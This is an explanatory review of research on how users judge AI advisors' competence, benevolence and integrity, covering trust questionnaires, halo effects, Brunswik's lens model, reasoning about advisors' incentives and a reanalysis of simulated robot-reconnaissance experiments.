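# Do users rate AI advisors on relevant information? Judgements of benevolence, competence and integrity, and their use as feedback

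## What are users asked to judge when they rate an AI advisor?

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends a choice to a person, who is free to follow or reject it. Examples include route planners, diagnostic aids for doctors, and chatbots that answer questions about money or health. Researchers who study these systems and companies that sell them often ask people afterwards what they thought of the advisor. They treat the answers as judgements of how good it is at the task, whether it works for the user's benefit, and whether it is honest.

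*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) analysed experiments in which a simulated robot entered a possibly dangerous building ahead of the participant, took readings from sensors that could be faulty, and recommended either putting on protective gear or going in without it. The participant followed or ignored the advice, survived or died in the simulation, and moved on to the next building. After the mission, the participant filled in a questionnaire that included the statement "The robot is concerned about my welfare", rated on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A rating of six counted as a high score for the robot's benevolence.

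Such scores are one kind of user feedback, which includes ratings, thumbs up or down, and choices between answers. Product teams use feedback to evaluate systems. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, offers developers a short questionnaire for checking whether users notice technical safeguards and for monitoring trust over time. Operators of public leaderboards show people answers from two models side by side and rank the models by how often each one wins. Developers also use feedback in training. They collect human ratings or preferences and fit a separate model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score new answers without a human, and training pushes the main system towards answers that score well. In each case, people treat the rating as information about the system, so it matters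 what users were judging when they gave it.

### Competence, benevolence and integrity

The usual account of trustworthiness comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) proposed that three traits cover everything that makes one party seem trustworthy to another. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definitions. Ability, which many later authors call competence, is the set of skills that gives a party influence "within some specific domain". Benevolence is how far the truster believes that the other party wants to do them good, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable.

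The definitions are narrower than the everyday meanings. Competence is specific to a domain, so a good tax advisor may be useless on medicine. Benevolence means goodwill towards the rater in particular. Integrity depends partly on the rater's principles, so two users with different values could give the same advisor different integrity scores without either being mistaken.

Lee and See (2004) adapted the three traits to automation. According to Schlicker and colleagues, they replaced ability with performance, meaning how well the automation achieves the operator's goals. They replaced benevolence with purpose, meaning whether the automation has a positive orientation towards the operator. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes purpose more plainly as why somebody built the automation. Lee and See replaced integrity with process, meaning whether the algorithms suit the situation.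 Process matches integrity only loosely, because an algorithm can suit its task and still produce misleading messages about what it has done.

Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish four things that people conflate in ordinary talk about trust. Actual trustworthiness is how trustworthy the advisor is. Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy a user infers it to be from whatever the user can observe. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to the advisor's actions, and reliance is the behaviour of taking its advice. A user may think highly of an advisor but still do the job personally when a mistake would be costly, or think poorly of it but follow its advice because time is short. Trait questionnaires measure only perceived trustworthiness.

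### Questions written for managers

In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) studied employees' trust in their top management over 14 months. Researchers have been rewording the study's questionnaire ever since. In *Fast-tracking Trust*, Hillner, Hope and colleagues used 16 of the questionnaire's items with people who had listened to a police handler trying to recruit an informant. In *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?*, Lee, Alarcon and Capiola (2022) print all 17 items in a version about "my boss", with six items on ability, five on benevolence and six on integrity.

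Turning a boss into a robot took more than a change of noun, as the items in Gurney and colleagues' paper show.

| Trait | About a boss, from Lee and colleagues | About a robot, from Gurney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | My boss is well qualified. | The robot is well qualified for this job. |
| Competence | (no counterpart) | The robot's camera is capable of making accurate readings. |
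| Benevolence | My boss is very concerned about my welfare. | The robot is concerned about my welfare. |
| Benevolence | My boss will go out of his/her way to help me. | Replaced: The robot understands my goals in the mission. |
| Integrity | I like my boss's values. | I like the robot's values. |
| Integrity | My boss has a strong sense of justice. | Dropped |

Gurney and colleagues dropped the item about going out of one's way because the robot's helpfulness was fixed in advance. They replaced it with an item about understanding someone's goals, which is closer to competence than to kindness, since a con artist needs to understand them too. They cut the integrity scale from six items to three because justice and fairness had no place in the mission and a third item implied that the robot would share its plans, which it never did. They expanded the competence scale to 13 items, most of them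 about the robot's sensors. They concede that moving a scale to a new domain already calls for fresh validation, that cutting items increases that need, and that people who study machines arguably need new questionnaires.

*Trusting Robocop*, a study of an autonomous robot, changed the original items less. Participants answered the full set of six items on ability, five on benevolence and six on integrity. The sample item for benevolence is "The robot is very concerned about others' welfare", where the original had "my" instead of "others'". The new wording is about kindness in general, while Mayer and colleagues defined benevolence as goodwill towards the person giving the rating. Answers to the integrity items were also less consistent with one another, scoring 0.76 on an index of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.95 for ability and 0.90 for benevolence.

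The Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, a questionnaire about human experts, has scales for expertise, integrity and benevolence. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, applied it to a human adviser in a simulated course-planning task. In some versions of the task, an AI assistant caught the adviser's mistakes. They measured trust in the assistant with a different instrument.

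### Three judgements, or two, or one

A questionnaire can have three sets of items without measuring three separate judgements. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. They take each group, or factor, as a sign of one underlying judgement.

The best evidence that users judge three separate traits comes from *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, 270 American Reddit users saw a post with an AI assistant's panel beside it, then rated the assistant on eleven items, including "This AI assistant is honest" and "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind". Average scores were 5.40 out of 7 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. The paper also reports an index that approaches 1 when two scales measure the same thing. Its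 highest value, for ability and integrity, was 0.676, below the usual limit of 0.90. In *The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI*, a three-factor model also fitted adolescents' answers to ten items about "my AI" well, scoring 0.99 on a fit index where 1 is perfect.

A good fit is limited evidence for a model, because a simpler one may fit just as well. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, compared three-factor and two-factor models using answers from 403 American adults in April 2026. The three-factor model scored 0.957 on the same fit index, and the two-factor model scored 0.955. In the three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so a respondent's score on one nearly determined their score on the other. The team merged the two into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality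 trust". Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, had made the same division when they built the questionnaire. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) also combines benevolence and integrity into one factor, which correlates at 0.66 with a separate competence factor. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) uses a somewhat different pair, an 18-item cognitive factor and a 9-item affective one.

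People do seem to judge an AI advisor's competence separately from its benevolence and integrity. Liu and colleagues told some participants that an American company had developed the chatbot and others that a Chinese company had. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust but did not change functionality trust.

Mao and colleagues found three traits, while Liu and colleagues found two. One possible reason is that the Reddit users had seen the assistant's work, while Liu's participants filled in the trust scale after reading a short product description and before talking to the chatbot. Liu's participants therefore had almost no information to help them tell a caring system from an honest one. But the two teams also used different questionnaires, and their data cannot separate these explanations.

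A more worrying possibility is that people mostly make one judgement. In what psychologists call a halo effect, a general impression of a person or product influences the answer to every item, including items on which the rater has no evidence. Lee and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when 484 workers rated their supervisors on the 17 items and 11 more from another trust questionnaire. The best-fitting model had one general factor that contributed to every item, plus three small factors, for ability, benevolence and integrity, to capture what the general factor didn't explain. The general factor accounted for 76% of the variance that the items shared, ability for 4%, benevolence for 10% and integrity for 8%.

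Even the leftover integrity factor is suspect. It rests almost entirely on two negatively worded items, including "My boss's actions and behaviors are not very consistent", so it seems to reflect a reaction to the phrasing more than a judgement of principles. The same item, with "robot" for "boss", is one of the three that remained in the robot questionnaire. Lee and colleagues did find that the leftover factors helped to predict outcomes such as workers' own misconduct and their plans to quit, but they leave open whether this is a real effect or a flaw in the scales.

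High correlations alone do not prove a halo. The workers rated different bosses, and capable bosses may be fairer and kinder than incapable ones. Liu's participants all read the same description apart from the chatbot's name and nationality, so their near-perfect correlation has to come from the respondents, some of whom are more trusting than others, or from the wording of the items. Yankouskaya and colleagues found something similar when 752 British users rated their main language model on eight qualities, including truthfulness, privacy and compliance with laws. The eight ratings formed a single factor. Few users can check how a company stores their conversations, so many probably based their privacy scores on a general impression.

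### Can software be benevolent?

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that machines have abilities just as people do, but that integrity and benevolence apply less clearly to machines, and that people may not see some machines as having these qualities at all. A blunter form of the objection is that a program wants nothing, so it cannot wish its user well or ill. On this view, "The robot is concerned about my welfare" is false of every robot, and any answer except "strongly disagree" is a mistake or a figure of speech.

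The complaint about the wording is fair, but the question is still meaningful because somebody built the advisor to do something that may or may not be good for the user. Two shopping assistants might have the same knowledge of the products, but one picks the item that best fits the shopper's budget and the other picks the item that earns the shop the largest commission. Neither has any feelings about the shopper, but a higher benevolence score for the first would be informative, because its recommendations serve the shopper rather than the shop. Lee and See's term "purpose" describes the same difference without referring to goodwill. Integrity is also still meaningful for an AI system, for instance as whether it reports its own confidence accurately.

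People also answer such items readily. All 270 participants in Mao and colleagues' final sample completed the trust scales, even though their average rating was only 2.61 out of 7 for statements such as "The AI assistant feels like a person". In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, 923 people responded to the statements that AI can "intentionally give wrong advice" and "intentionally do bad things". Their answers to the two statements were closely correlated and formed a distrust factor, separate from the items on whether AI is fair or trustworthy.

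Users can readily rate an AI advisor's benevolence while judging something else, such as how much it seems like a person. Gurney and colleagues suggest that asking whether a machine acted benevolently may itself prompt people to think of it in human terms. In data from Mao and colleagues, among users who found the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more like a person also rated it as more benevolent (a standardised coefficient of 0.335), while their ratings of its integrity and ability hardly differed (0.071 and 0.015). Yet all users within a condition saw an identical panel, so differences in how personlike the assistant seemed to them were not evidence of whose interests it served. The team took both measures in one survey, so the influence could also run the other way, with users who felt looked after coming to see the assistant as more like a person.

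## What makes a cue relevant or irrelevant to a rating?

Nobody can directly observe an advisor's benevolence, competence or integrity. A user has to infer them from the interface, the advisor's tone, its recommendations and perhaps how those turned out. Psychologists call such observable things cues. A cue is relevant to a trait if it varies with that trait in the setting where the user gives the rating. For example, the size of the commission on the items a shopping assistant picks is relevant to its benevolence, but the colour of its logo is not.

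### The lens model

Psychologists often describe this kind of inference with the lens model. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace it to Fritz Heider and his colleague Egon Brunswik, who used it to study visual perception. On one side of the model is a property the judge cannot see, called the criterion, and on the other is the judgement. The cues are the lens between them. A cue's ecological validity is how strongly it is related to the criterion, and its utilisation is how strongly it is related to the judgement. People judge accurately when they rely most on the cues with the highest ecological validity.

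In 1955 Kenneth Hammond used the model to study ten clinical psychologists, each of whom estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. Hammond had the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, so he could calculate how well each feature predicted IQ, how much each clinician relied on it, and how closely the estimates followed the scores. The median correlation between estimates and scores was 0.47.

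Even a relevant cue can mislead in a single case. An assistant that serves its user well will sometimes recommend the item with the largest commission because that item is also the best one. So a judge who weighs every cue perfectly will still make some mistakes.

### Four conditions for an accurate judgement

*Towards Warranted Trust* (Schlicker and Langer, 2021) applied the lens model to AI systems and combined it with a theory of how people judge one another's personalities. Schlicker and colleagues developed the result into the Trustworthiness Assessment Model. In this model, a user judges a system accurately only if relevant cues exist (relevance) and the user has access to them (availability), notices them (detection), and interprets and weighs them correctly (utilisation).

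Relevance fails when users rely on a cue that has little to do with the trait. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a humanlike manner, which can raise trust even though a designer can give it to any system, regardless of what the system can do. A brand's popularity is a weak cue for a similar reason. Availability fails when a relevant cue exists but users can't access it. For instance, the quality of the training data strongly affects how well a system works, but users may have no access to information about it. If the developer publishes that information behind a faint hyperlink, it is available, and the problem becomes detection.

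Utilisation can go wrong even when the user has the right information. Lay people seem to give more weight to a few of their own experiences with a system than to large-scale tests. They also judge a system more harshly for an error early in the interaction than for a late one. A harder question about utilisation is whether a good outcome is fair evidence of an advisor's competence.

The developer largely controls relevance and availability, while detection and utilisation depend more on the user. Cue misuse means giving weight to an irrelevant cue or too little weight to a relevant one. Users cannot misuse a cue that the developer has hidden, so a user who has only a polished interface to go on may rate competence inaccurately without having overlooked anything.

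People do notice polished interfaces. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) cites a survey in which 2,500 people judged websites and mentioned "design look" more often than any other cue. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares views of a university's own chatbot with views of ChatGPT, also names interface design as a cue that can strongly affect judgements despite its loose connection to a system's qualities. It proposes applying the same four conditions to users' beliefs about privacy and false answers. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues interviewed 65 people about a virtual doctor based on a language model. The participants' trust ranged from none to complete, and they differed in how they looked for cues and interpreted them.

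Two users can disagree about an advisor's competence or integrity without either being wrong. In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, a system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on its user's standards and circumstances. A novice may reasonably call a diagnostic aid competent at 85% accuracy, while an expert who does better alone may want 95%. A skin-cancer detector might be 95% accurate for users with light skin and 80% accurate for users with dark skin.

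### The lens model equation

The lens model also has a mathematical form, which allows researchers to work out why a set of judgements is inaccurate. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set it out as follows. The researcher takes many cases, such as many advisors that one user has rated, and fits two regressions to the same cues. One predicts the true trait and the other predicts the user's rating. The accuracy of the ratings is then

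r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The table defines the symbols and gives their values for two imaginary users.

| Symbol | Meaning | User led by tone | User led by interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement: the correlation between the ratings and the true trait | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| G | Matching: the correlation between the trait as predicted from the cues and the rating as predicted from the cues | 0.27 | 0.96 |
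| R_e | Predictability: how well the cues predict the true trait | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| R_s | Consistency: how well the cues predict the user's ratings | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| C | The correlation between the errors of the two regressions | 0 | 0 |

Both users rate advisors on benevolence and have two cues: whose interests the recommendations serve, and how warm the tone is. The cues are uncorrelated and standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. True benevolence depends on interests with a weight of 0.8 and does not depend on warmth, so R_e is 0.8.

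The user led by tone gives interests a weight of 0.2 and warmth a weight of 0.7. Because the cues are uncorrelated, R_s is √(0.2² + 0.7²), or about 0.73. Only the part of the rating that comes from interests is related to benevolence, so G is 0.2 divided by 0.73, or about 0.27. With C at zero, achievement is 0.27 × 0.8 × 0.73, which is 0.16. The user led by interests reverses these weights. R_s is still 0.73, but G rises to 0.7 divided by 0.73, or 0.96, and achievement rises to 0.56.

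The two users are equally consistent and have the same information, so all of the difference between them comes from matching. Collecting more ratings would not remove it. If a company averaged the scores of many users who were all led by tone, their random inconsistencies would cancel out and R_s would approach 1, but achievement would reach only 0.22. With users led by interests, it would reach 0.77.

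C is above zero when users respond to something real that the researcher did not list as a cue, or when they combine the cues in a way that a weighted sum does not capture. For example, a user might notice that an assistant never mentions a rival shop's cheaper products. If the researcher had measured only the two cues in the example, this user's ratings would look noisy even though they were partly well founded.

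Karelaia and Hogarth averaged results from 259 judgement tasks and found a mean achievement of 0.55 and a mean matching of 0.81, so the user led by interests is fairly typical. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* covers 43 tasks and reports a mean achievement of 0.42 overall and 0.22 for studies in psychology. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more, and a conversation with a chatbot offers far more than three.

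These averages may also not apply to AI advisors, because every task in Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis had a criterion that researchers could measure, such as a test score. For AI advisors on the market, there is no comparable measure of benevolence to check users' ratings against.

### How experiments test for misuse

Researchers can work around the missing score by holding the advisor's behaviour fixed, varying one cue at random between groups of participants, and checking whether the rating changes. If two groups receive the same recommendations with the same mistakes, and one group rates the advisor as more competent, the cue must have caused the difference. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) uses this method. Its participants saw identical information as either AI-generated or ordinary search results, and the AI versions could include references, highlighted uncertainty, explanations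 or the share of other users who had found the answer helpful. The researchers designed these additions to be independent of the information itself.

To test whether users neglect a relevant cue, researchers need the reverse design, changing what the advisor does but not how it is presented. If the rating stays the same, that is a sign that users are missing something.

The test can also find no evidence that a cue affects ratings. Mao and colleagues randomly varied whether the assistant's panel displayed one function or three, and whether it gave a brief rationale. Users who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more kinds of things. But after correction for testing six outcomes, neither the number of functions nor the rationale had a reliable overall effect on anything else, including all three trait ratings. With 270 participants, the study could have missed small effects.

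In the same data, users who thought the assistant more versatile also tended to think it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent rated it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence. A survey without random assignment would therefore have suggested that adding functions to a panel makes an assistant seem kinder and more honest.

Asking people which cues they used gives even weaker evidence, since they may not know. *CRiDiT* (2026), a study of trust during financial, legal and other tasks, collected such remarks. Participants most often mentioned the flow of the reasoning and whether the answer rested on sources, both of which sound relevant. Structure, clarity and tone also affected how reliable they found the system, even when the content was correct. One participant said, "Bullet lists are better than text". The paper treats these remarks as background because its trust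 scores could not show what participants were responding to.

If ratings change in such an experiment, the cue influences users. That alone doesn't show that they are misusing it, because the experimenter has removed a connection that may hold elsewhere. References usually make an answer easier to check, so trusting a referenced answer more is a sensible habit, even if it has no basis in an experiment where the information is identical. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* makes a similar point about the tendency to give other people's advice too little weight. Participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, but outside it, trusting too readily can do them serious harm. The important question for user feedback is whether the cue is relevant where companies collect the ratings.

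### When a cue stops being relevant

The relevance of a warm tone as a cue depends on the setting. Among people, warmth may accompany good intentions, since it is tiring to fake and listeners sometimes notice when it is faked. But a designer can give the same warm tone to an AI advisor that serves the user and to one that serves a shop.

Suppose that the two cues correlate at 0.5 among human advisors, so that warmer advisors tend to serve their clients' interests better. The imaginary user led by tone would then judge benevolence with an accuracy of a little over 0.4. If the same user gave each cue the same weight when judging AI advisors whose tone is unrelated to their purpose, the accuracy would be 0.16.

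DeSteno (2012) studied both settings with real people. In the first study, strangers met in pairs and later played an economic game. Participants judged more accurately how trustworthy their partner would be when they could see the partner's nonverbal behaviour, and a particular set of gestures predicted how people played. In the second study, participants talked with a robot called Nexi. According to Northeastern University's *Trusty robot helps us understand human social cues*, two hidden experimenters controlled the robot's voice and movements. When it touched its face and hands, leaned back or crossed its arms, people did not expect it to cooperate and kept their money. Scientific American's *Psychologists Uncover Hidden Signals of Trust* adds that they liked the robot just as much, so the gestures affected their trust in it but not their general impression of it.

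The gestures were relevant among the human pairs because they were associated with how people played. The experimenters chose the robot's gestures, so the participants were applying a rule that was useful with people to a robot whose gestures had no such link to its play. The study's design may also have helped the rule work among humans, because the participants didn't know that a game was coming and had no reason to hide their intentions.

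Job applications provide an example from a real market. Tailoring a cover letter to a particular job used to take time, and this effort gave employers some information about the applicant. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job posts, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from Freelancer.com to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before language models.

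Cui and colleagues also found that employers turned to workers' past records instead, and that experienced employers discounted the letters more than others did. People can evidently stop using a cue after it loses its value. But an employer sees how a hired worker performs, while the user of an AI advisor may never learn whether a recommendation was chosen to benefit somebody else. Users probably would not learn to discount a warm tone as quickly.

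### Weighing intentions and incentives

If tone is a poor guide to benevolence, what should a user look at? Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how an ideal listener would treat advice from someone who may have something to gain. They assume that the advisor values an action a, such as signing up for a credit card, according to

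R_joint(a) = λ·R_L(a) + (1−λ)·R_S(a)

R_L is the listener's reward from the action, and R_S is the advisor's (the "speaker's"). The weight λ is the advisor's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The advisor tends to give the recommendation that leads to the highest joint reward. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer whether the option is good, by comparing how likely the recommendation would be if the option were good with how likely it would be if the option were bad.

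Suppose a good card is worth 1 to the listener and a bad card is worth −1. An advisor with λ = 0.5 and nothing to gain values a recommendation at 0.5 if the card is good and −0.5 if it is bad, so it recommends only good cards. Now add a referral bonus worth 2 to the advisor. The values become 1.5 and 0.5, so the advisor recommends the card either way and the listener learns nothing from the advice. If λ is 0.9, the values with the bonus are 1.1 and −0.7, and the recommendation is informative again. A rational listener should therefore discount advice when the advisor gains from it, but discount it less when the advisor is benevolent.

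*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tested these predictions on 626 Americans. In one scenario, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a credit card and stood to receive a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how much they agreed that the card was a better choice for them than other cards. Two more scenarios were about buying a house and taking a medicine. Bonuses lowered belief in the recommendation, but less so when the advisor seemed to care about the participant. In every scenario, average answers for the 16 combinations of advisor and bonus correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or more.

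That result alone did not show that people reason in this way, because a crude rule that subtracts the incentive from the benevolence explained just as much of the variation. So a further experiment, with 555 people, gave both sides a share in the gain, for instance by splitting the referral bonus. A larger bonus now raised belief in the advice, as the model predicts, whereas the crude rule predicts a fall. This is good evidence that people can treat the same cue in opposite ways when the setting calls for it. However, the experimenters helped them by explaining that the payoffs went together, and excluded 83 people who had not understood this.

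Other work finds much less vigilance. In the experiments of *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), incentives changed how accurately people answered, but few participants consistently understood even the direction of the change, and many ignored other people's incentives when deciding how much to rely on their answers. The results may differ because one task was easier than the other. A referral bonus printed beside a recommendation is easy to interpret, especially when the participant sees four different bonuses in a row. Participants in *Attention and Social Learning* had to infer how a reward for accuracy would affect someone else's attention. Judging an AI advisor that earns a hidden commission is more like this harder task, and often the user would not know about the incentive at all.

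Participants in the vigilance experiments rated the card again for each bonus, but they rated how much each recommender cared about them only once, after all the bonuses. The results therefore do not show whether a bonus also changes how benevolent the recommender seems. A referral bonus is relevant to how far to believe a friend's advice, but it does not make the friend less kind. These two judgements are harder to separate for an AI advisor, because the company that earns the commission may also decide how much weight the system gives to the user's interests. The commission is evidence about λ as well as R_S, so a user who learns of it has reason to lower the benevolence rating too.

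Even a fully rational listener needs a fair estimate of λ. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) notes that skilled manipulators get past people's vigilance by building a relationship or doing favours. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research suggesting that listeners are not on guard against speakers who anticipate how they will interpret a message and exploit it. A warm tone could also lower a user's guard. If it leads the user to estimate λ at 0.9 when the true value is 0.5, they will discount the advice far too little for a commission they know about.

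## Do users credit or blame the advisor for their own decisions?

The result of a task depends on both the advice and what the user does with it. Gurney and colleagues illustrate this with two equally able students who use the same fallible program to find papers for a literature review and receive the same suggestions. By luck, one student follows the good suggestions and ignores the bad ones, while the other chooses less well and gets a lower grade. The program gave both students identical help, so their grades should not affect how they rate it. Gurney and colleagues expected the student with the better grade to rate it higher anyway, and they looked for this pattern in data from two earlier experiments with the reconnaissance robot.

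### The two experiments

In both experiments, a threat inside a building killed any participant who entered without protective gear. The gear always worked, but it took time to put on.

In Study 1, each participant completed three missions of eight buildings with the same version of the robot, so each made 24 choices. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) describe a matching design in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, which the robot used to turn sensor readings into advice.) They recruited 220 people in the United States and used eight versions of the robot. Four versions were always right. The other four had a faulty camera and sometimes called a building safe when a gunman was inside, which lowered their accuracy to about 80%. Some versions gave only a recommendation, and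 others also gave their confidence level or readings from two or three sensors. A death sent the participant back to the start of the mission.

Study 2 was a single mission of 45 buildings. Its three robots differed only in their explanations. One gave none, one gave the reason for each recommendation, and one gave the reason and described what it had learned from its latest result. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes what seems to be the same mission. The robot always made the same five mistakes in the same order, two deadly and three innocuous.

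The original researchers had scripted the sensor readings, so everyone with the same version of the robot received the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations, and their results differed only because they made different choices. Participants rated the robot's traits after each mission, and Gurney and colleagues averaged the three sets of ratings in Study 1. The original researchers had included the trait questionnaire routinely and had not planned to test whether results affect ratings.

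### Correct choices and higher ratings

The analysis was a regression of each trait rating on the participant's choices:

Y = β₀ + β_CP·CP + β_FP·FP + β_Treat·T + ε

Y is the rating, T is the version of the robot, CP is the share of choices that were correct, and FP is the share of recommendations the participant followed. The coefficient β_CP therefore measures how ratings differ between participants who had similar robots and followed them equally often, but made different numbers of correct choices. The table gives its value for each trait, with the standard error in brackets.

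| Trait | Study 1 | Study 2 (n = 159) |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 3.016 (1.262), n = 199 | 4.522 (1.640) |
| Integrity | 1.913 (0.894), n = 199 | −0.707 (1.605) |
| Competence | 0.122 (1.453), n = 78 | 3.034 (1.377) |

A coefficient of 3.016 is the predicted difference in benevolence ratings between a participant who made no correct choices and one who made only correct choices. Participants' actual results did not span that range, and the average participant in Study 1 made about 21 correct choices out of 24. Dividing the coefficient by 24 gives a more useful figure of about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale for each additional correct choice. In Study 2, the figure is 0.10 points.

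Benevolence was the only trait with a significant coefficient in both studies. The coefficient for integrity was significant only in Study 1, and the one for competence only in Study 2. Even in Study 2, adding CP and FP to the competence model did not significantly improve its fit (p = 0.079). The nonsignificant result for competence in Study 1 is weak evidence against an effect, because only 78 participants completed that scale.

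The effects are also modest. Adding the two measures of participants' choices to the model raised the explained variance in benevolence ratings from 5.2% to 9.9% in Study 1 and from 2.5% to 11.4% in Study 2. The table contains six tests, and after a strict correction for multiple testing, only the benevolence result in Study 2 would remain significant, by a narrow margin.

### Whose mistakes lowered the ratings?

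Making correct choices is hard to separate from following the robot. If the robot is never wrong, they are the same thing. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) found a correlation of 0.957 between the two in an experiment with six versions of the robot.

If the robot does err, a participant makes a correct choice by following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. It follows that

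correct choices = recommendations followed + robot's mistakes − 2 × mistakes followed

Everyone in Study 2 received the same mistaken recommendations. So when two participants followed the same number of recommendations, the one with fewer correct choices must have followed more of the mistaken ones. The next table applies the coefficients from Study 2, including those on FP (−5.211 for benevolence and −2.884 for competence), to three imaginary users.

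| | Selective user | Misled user | Stubborn user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 40) | 29 | 26 | 19 |
| Mistakes followed (of 5) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Correct choices (of 45) | 33 | 27 | 23 |
| Predicted benevolence rating, relative to the selective user | 0 | −0.60 | +0.15 |
| Predicted competence rating, relative to the selective user | 0 | −0.40 | −0.03 |

The stubborn user makes the fewest correct choices because they ignore a lot of good advice, yet the model predicts nearly the same ratings from them as from the selective user. Only the misled user's predicted ratings are clearly lower. This suggests that participants in Study 2 rated the robot lower when they had followed its mistakes, but did not blame it when they had ignored good advice. These combined effects are rough estimates because the paper does not report their margin of error.

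The same arithmetic gives a less clear result for Study 1. Benevolence ratings were about 0.17 points lower for each mistaken recommendation a participant followed, and about 0.08 points lower for each correct one they ignored. But participants who already doubted the robot probably ignored it more often, which would produce the second figure even if nobody blamed the robot for their own decisions.

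Gurney and colleagues describe the worse results as the product of users' own behaviour. This is true in that misled users could have rejected the robot's bad advice, as others did, but the robot still gave them that advice.

### Could the lower ratings be reasonable?

Participants did not know that the researchers had scripted the robot's mistakes, so they could treat what happened as evidence about the robot, as they would with a real product. A rational user might lower the robot's rating after a bad mission.

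Suppose a user starts out thinking that every level of accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then sees the robot give 40 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the user should expect the robot to be right in 41/47, or 87%, of future cases, whatever the user's own choices were. Participants in the original testbed learned on entering the building whether the robot had been right, even if they had ignored its advice. If Study 2 kept this feature, the selective user and the misled user had the same evidence about the robot's accuracy and should have rated its competence equally.

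The objection is more convincing if people overlooked mistakes that did them no harm. Suppose the selective user noticed only the one mistake they followed and counted the other 44 recommendations as right. Their estimate would be 45/47, or 96%. A misled user who noticed only the four mistakes they followed would estimate 42/47, or 89%. Both would be reasoning correctly from what they had noticed. In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, this would be a failure of detection rather than utilisation.

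Benevolence ratings are harder to defend in this way, because a faulty camera is not a sign of ill will. A suspicious user might suspect sabotage after a deadly mistake, but a user who saw the same mistake and avoided it would have just as much reason to suspect it.

The objection therefore narrows the finding, but users who could have seen the same record still gave different ratings depending on whether the robot's mistakes had hurt them. Even this difference may be partly fair, because Gurney and colleagues count the harm that bad recommendations cause as legitimate information for a rating. If that includes harm to the person giving the rating, the misled user has a reason to rate the robot lower than the selective user does. The rating would then describe the advisor's effect on that user, which is different from the quality of its advice.

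### Other differences between participants

Nobody assigned participants to make good or bad choices, so those who chose well may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their ratings. One obvious possible difference is how well they understood the robot. In the six-robot experiment, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.712 between how well participants felt they understood the robot's decisions and how competent they thought it was. Someone who understood an explanation could use it to catch a mistake, and would have good reason to find the robot helpful.

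Study 1 also controlled incompletely for differences between its eight robots. Its regression used four terms, which adjusted for ability and type of explanation separately but not for combinations of the two. Wang and colleagues found that the combinations mattered a great deal. When the faulty robot explained nothing, participants made correct decisions 71.9% of the time and rated its competence at 4.31 out of 7. When it gave explanations, they made correct decisions 87% to 92% of the time and rated its competence at about 6.1. If benevolence ratings followed a similar pattern, part of the coefficient in Study 1 reflects real differences between the robots. Study 2 is better on this point because its controls cover all three of its robots.

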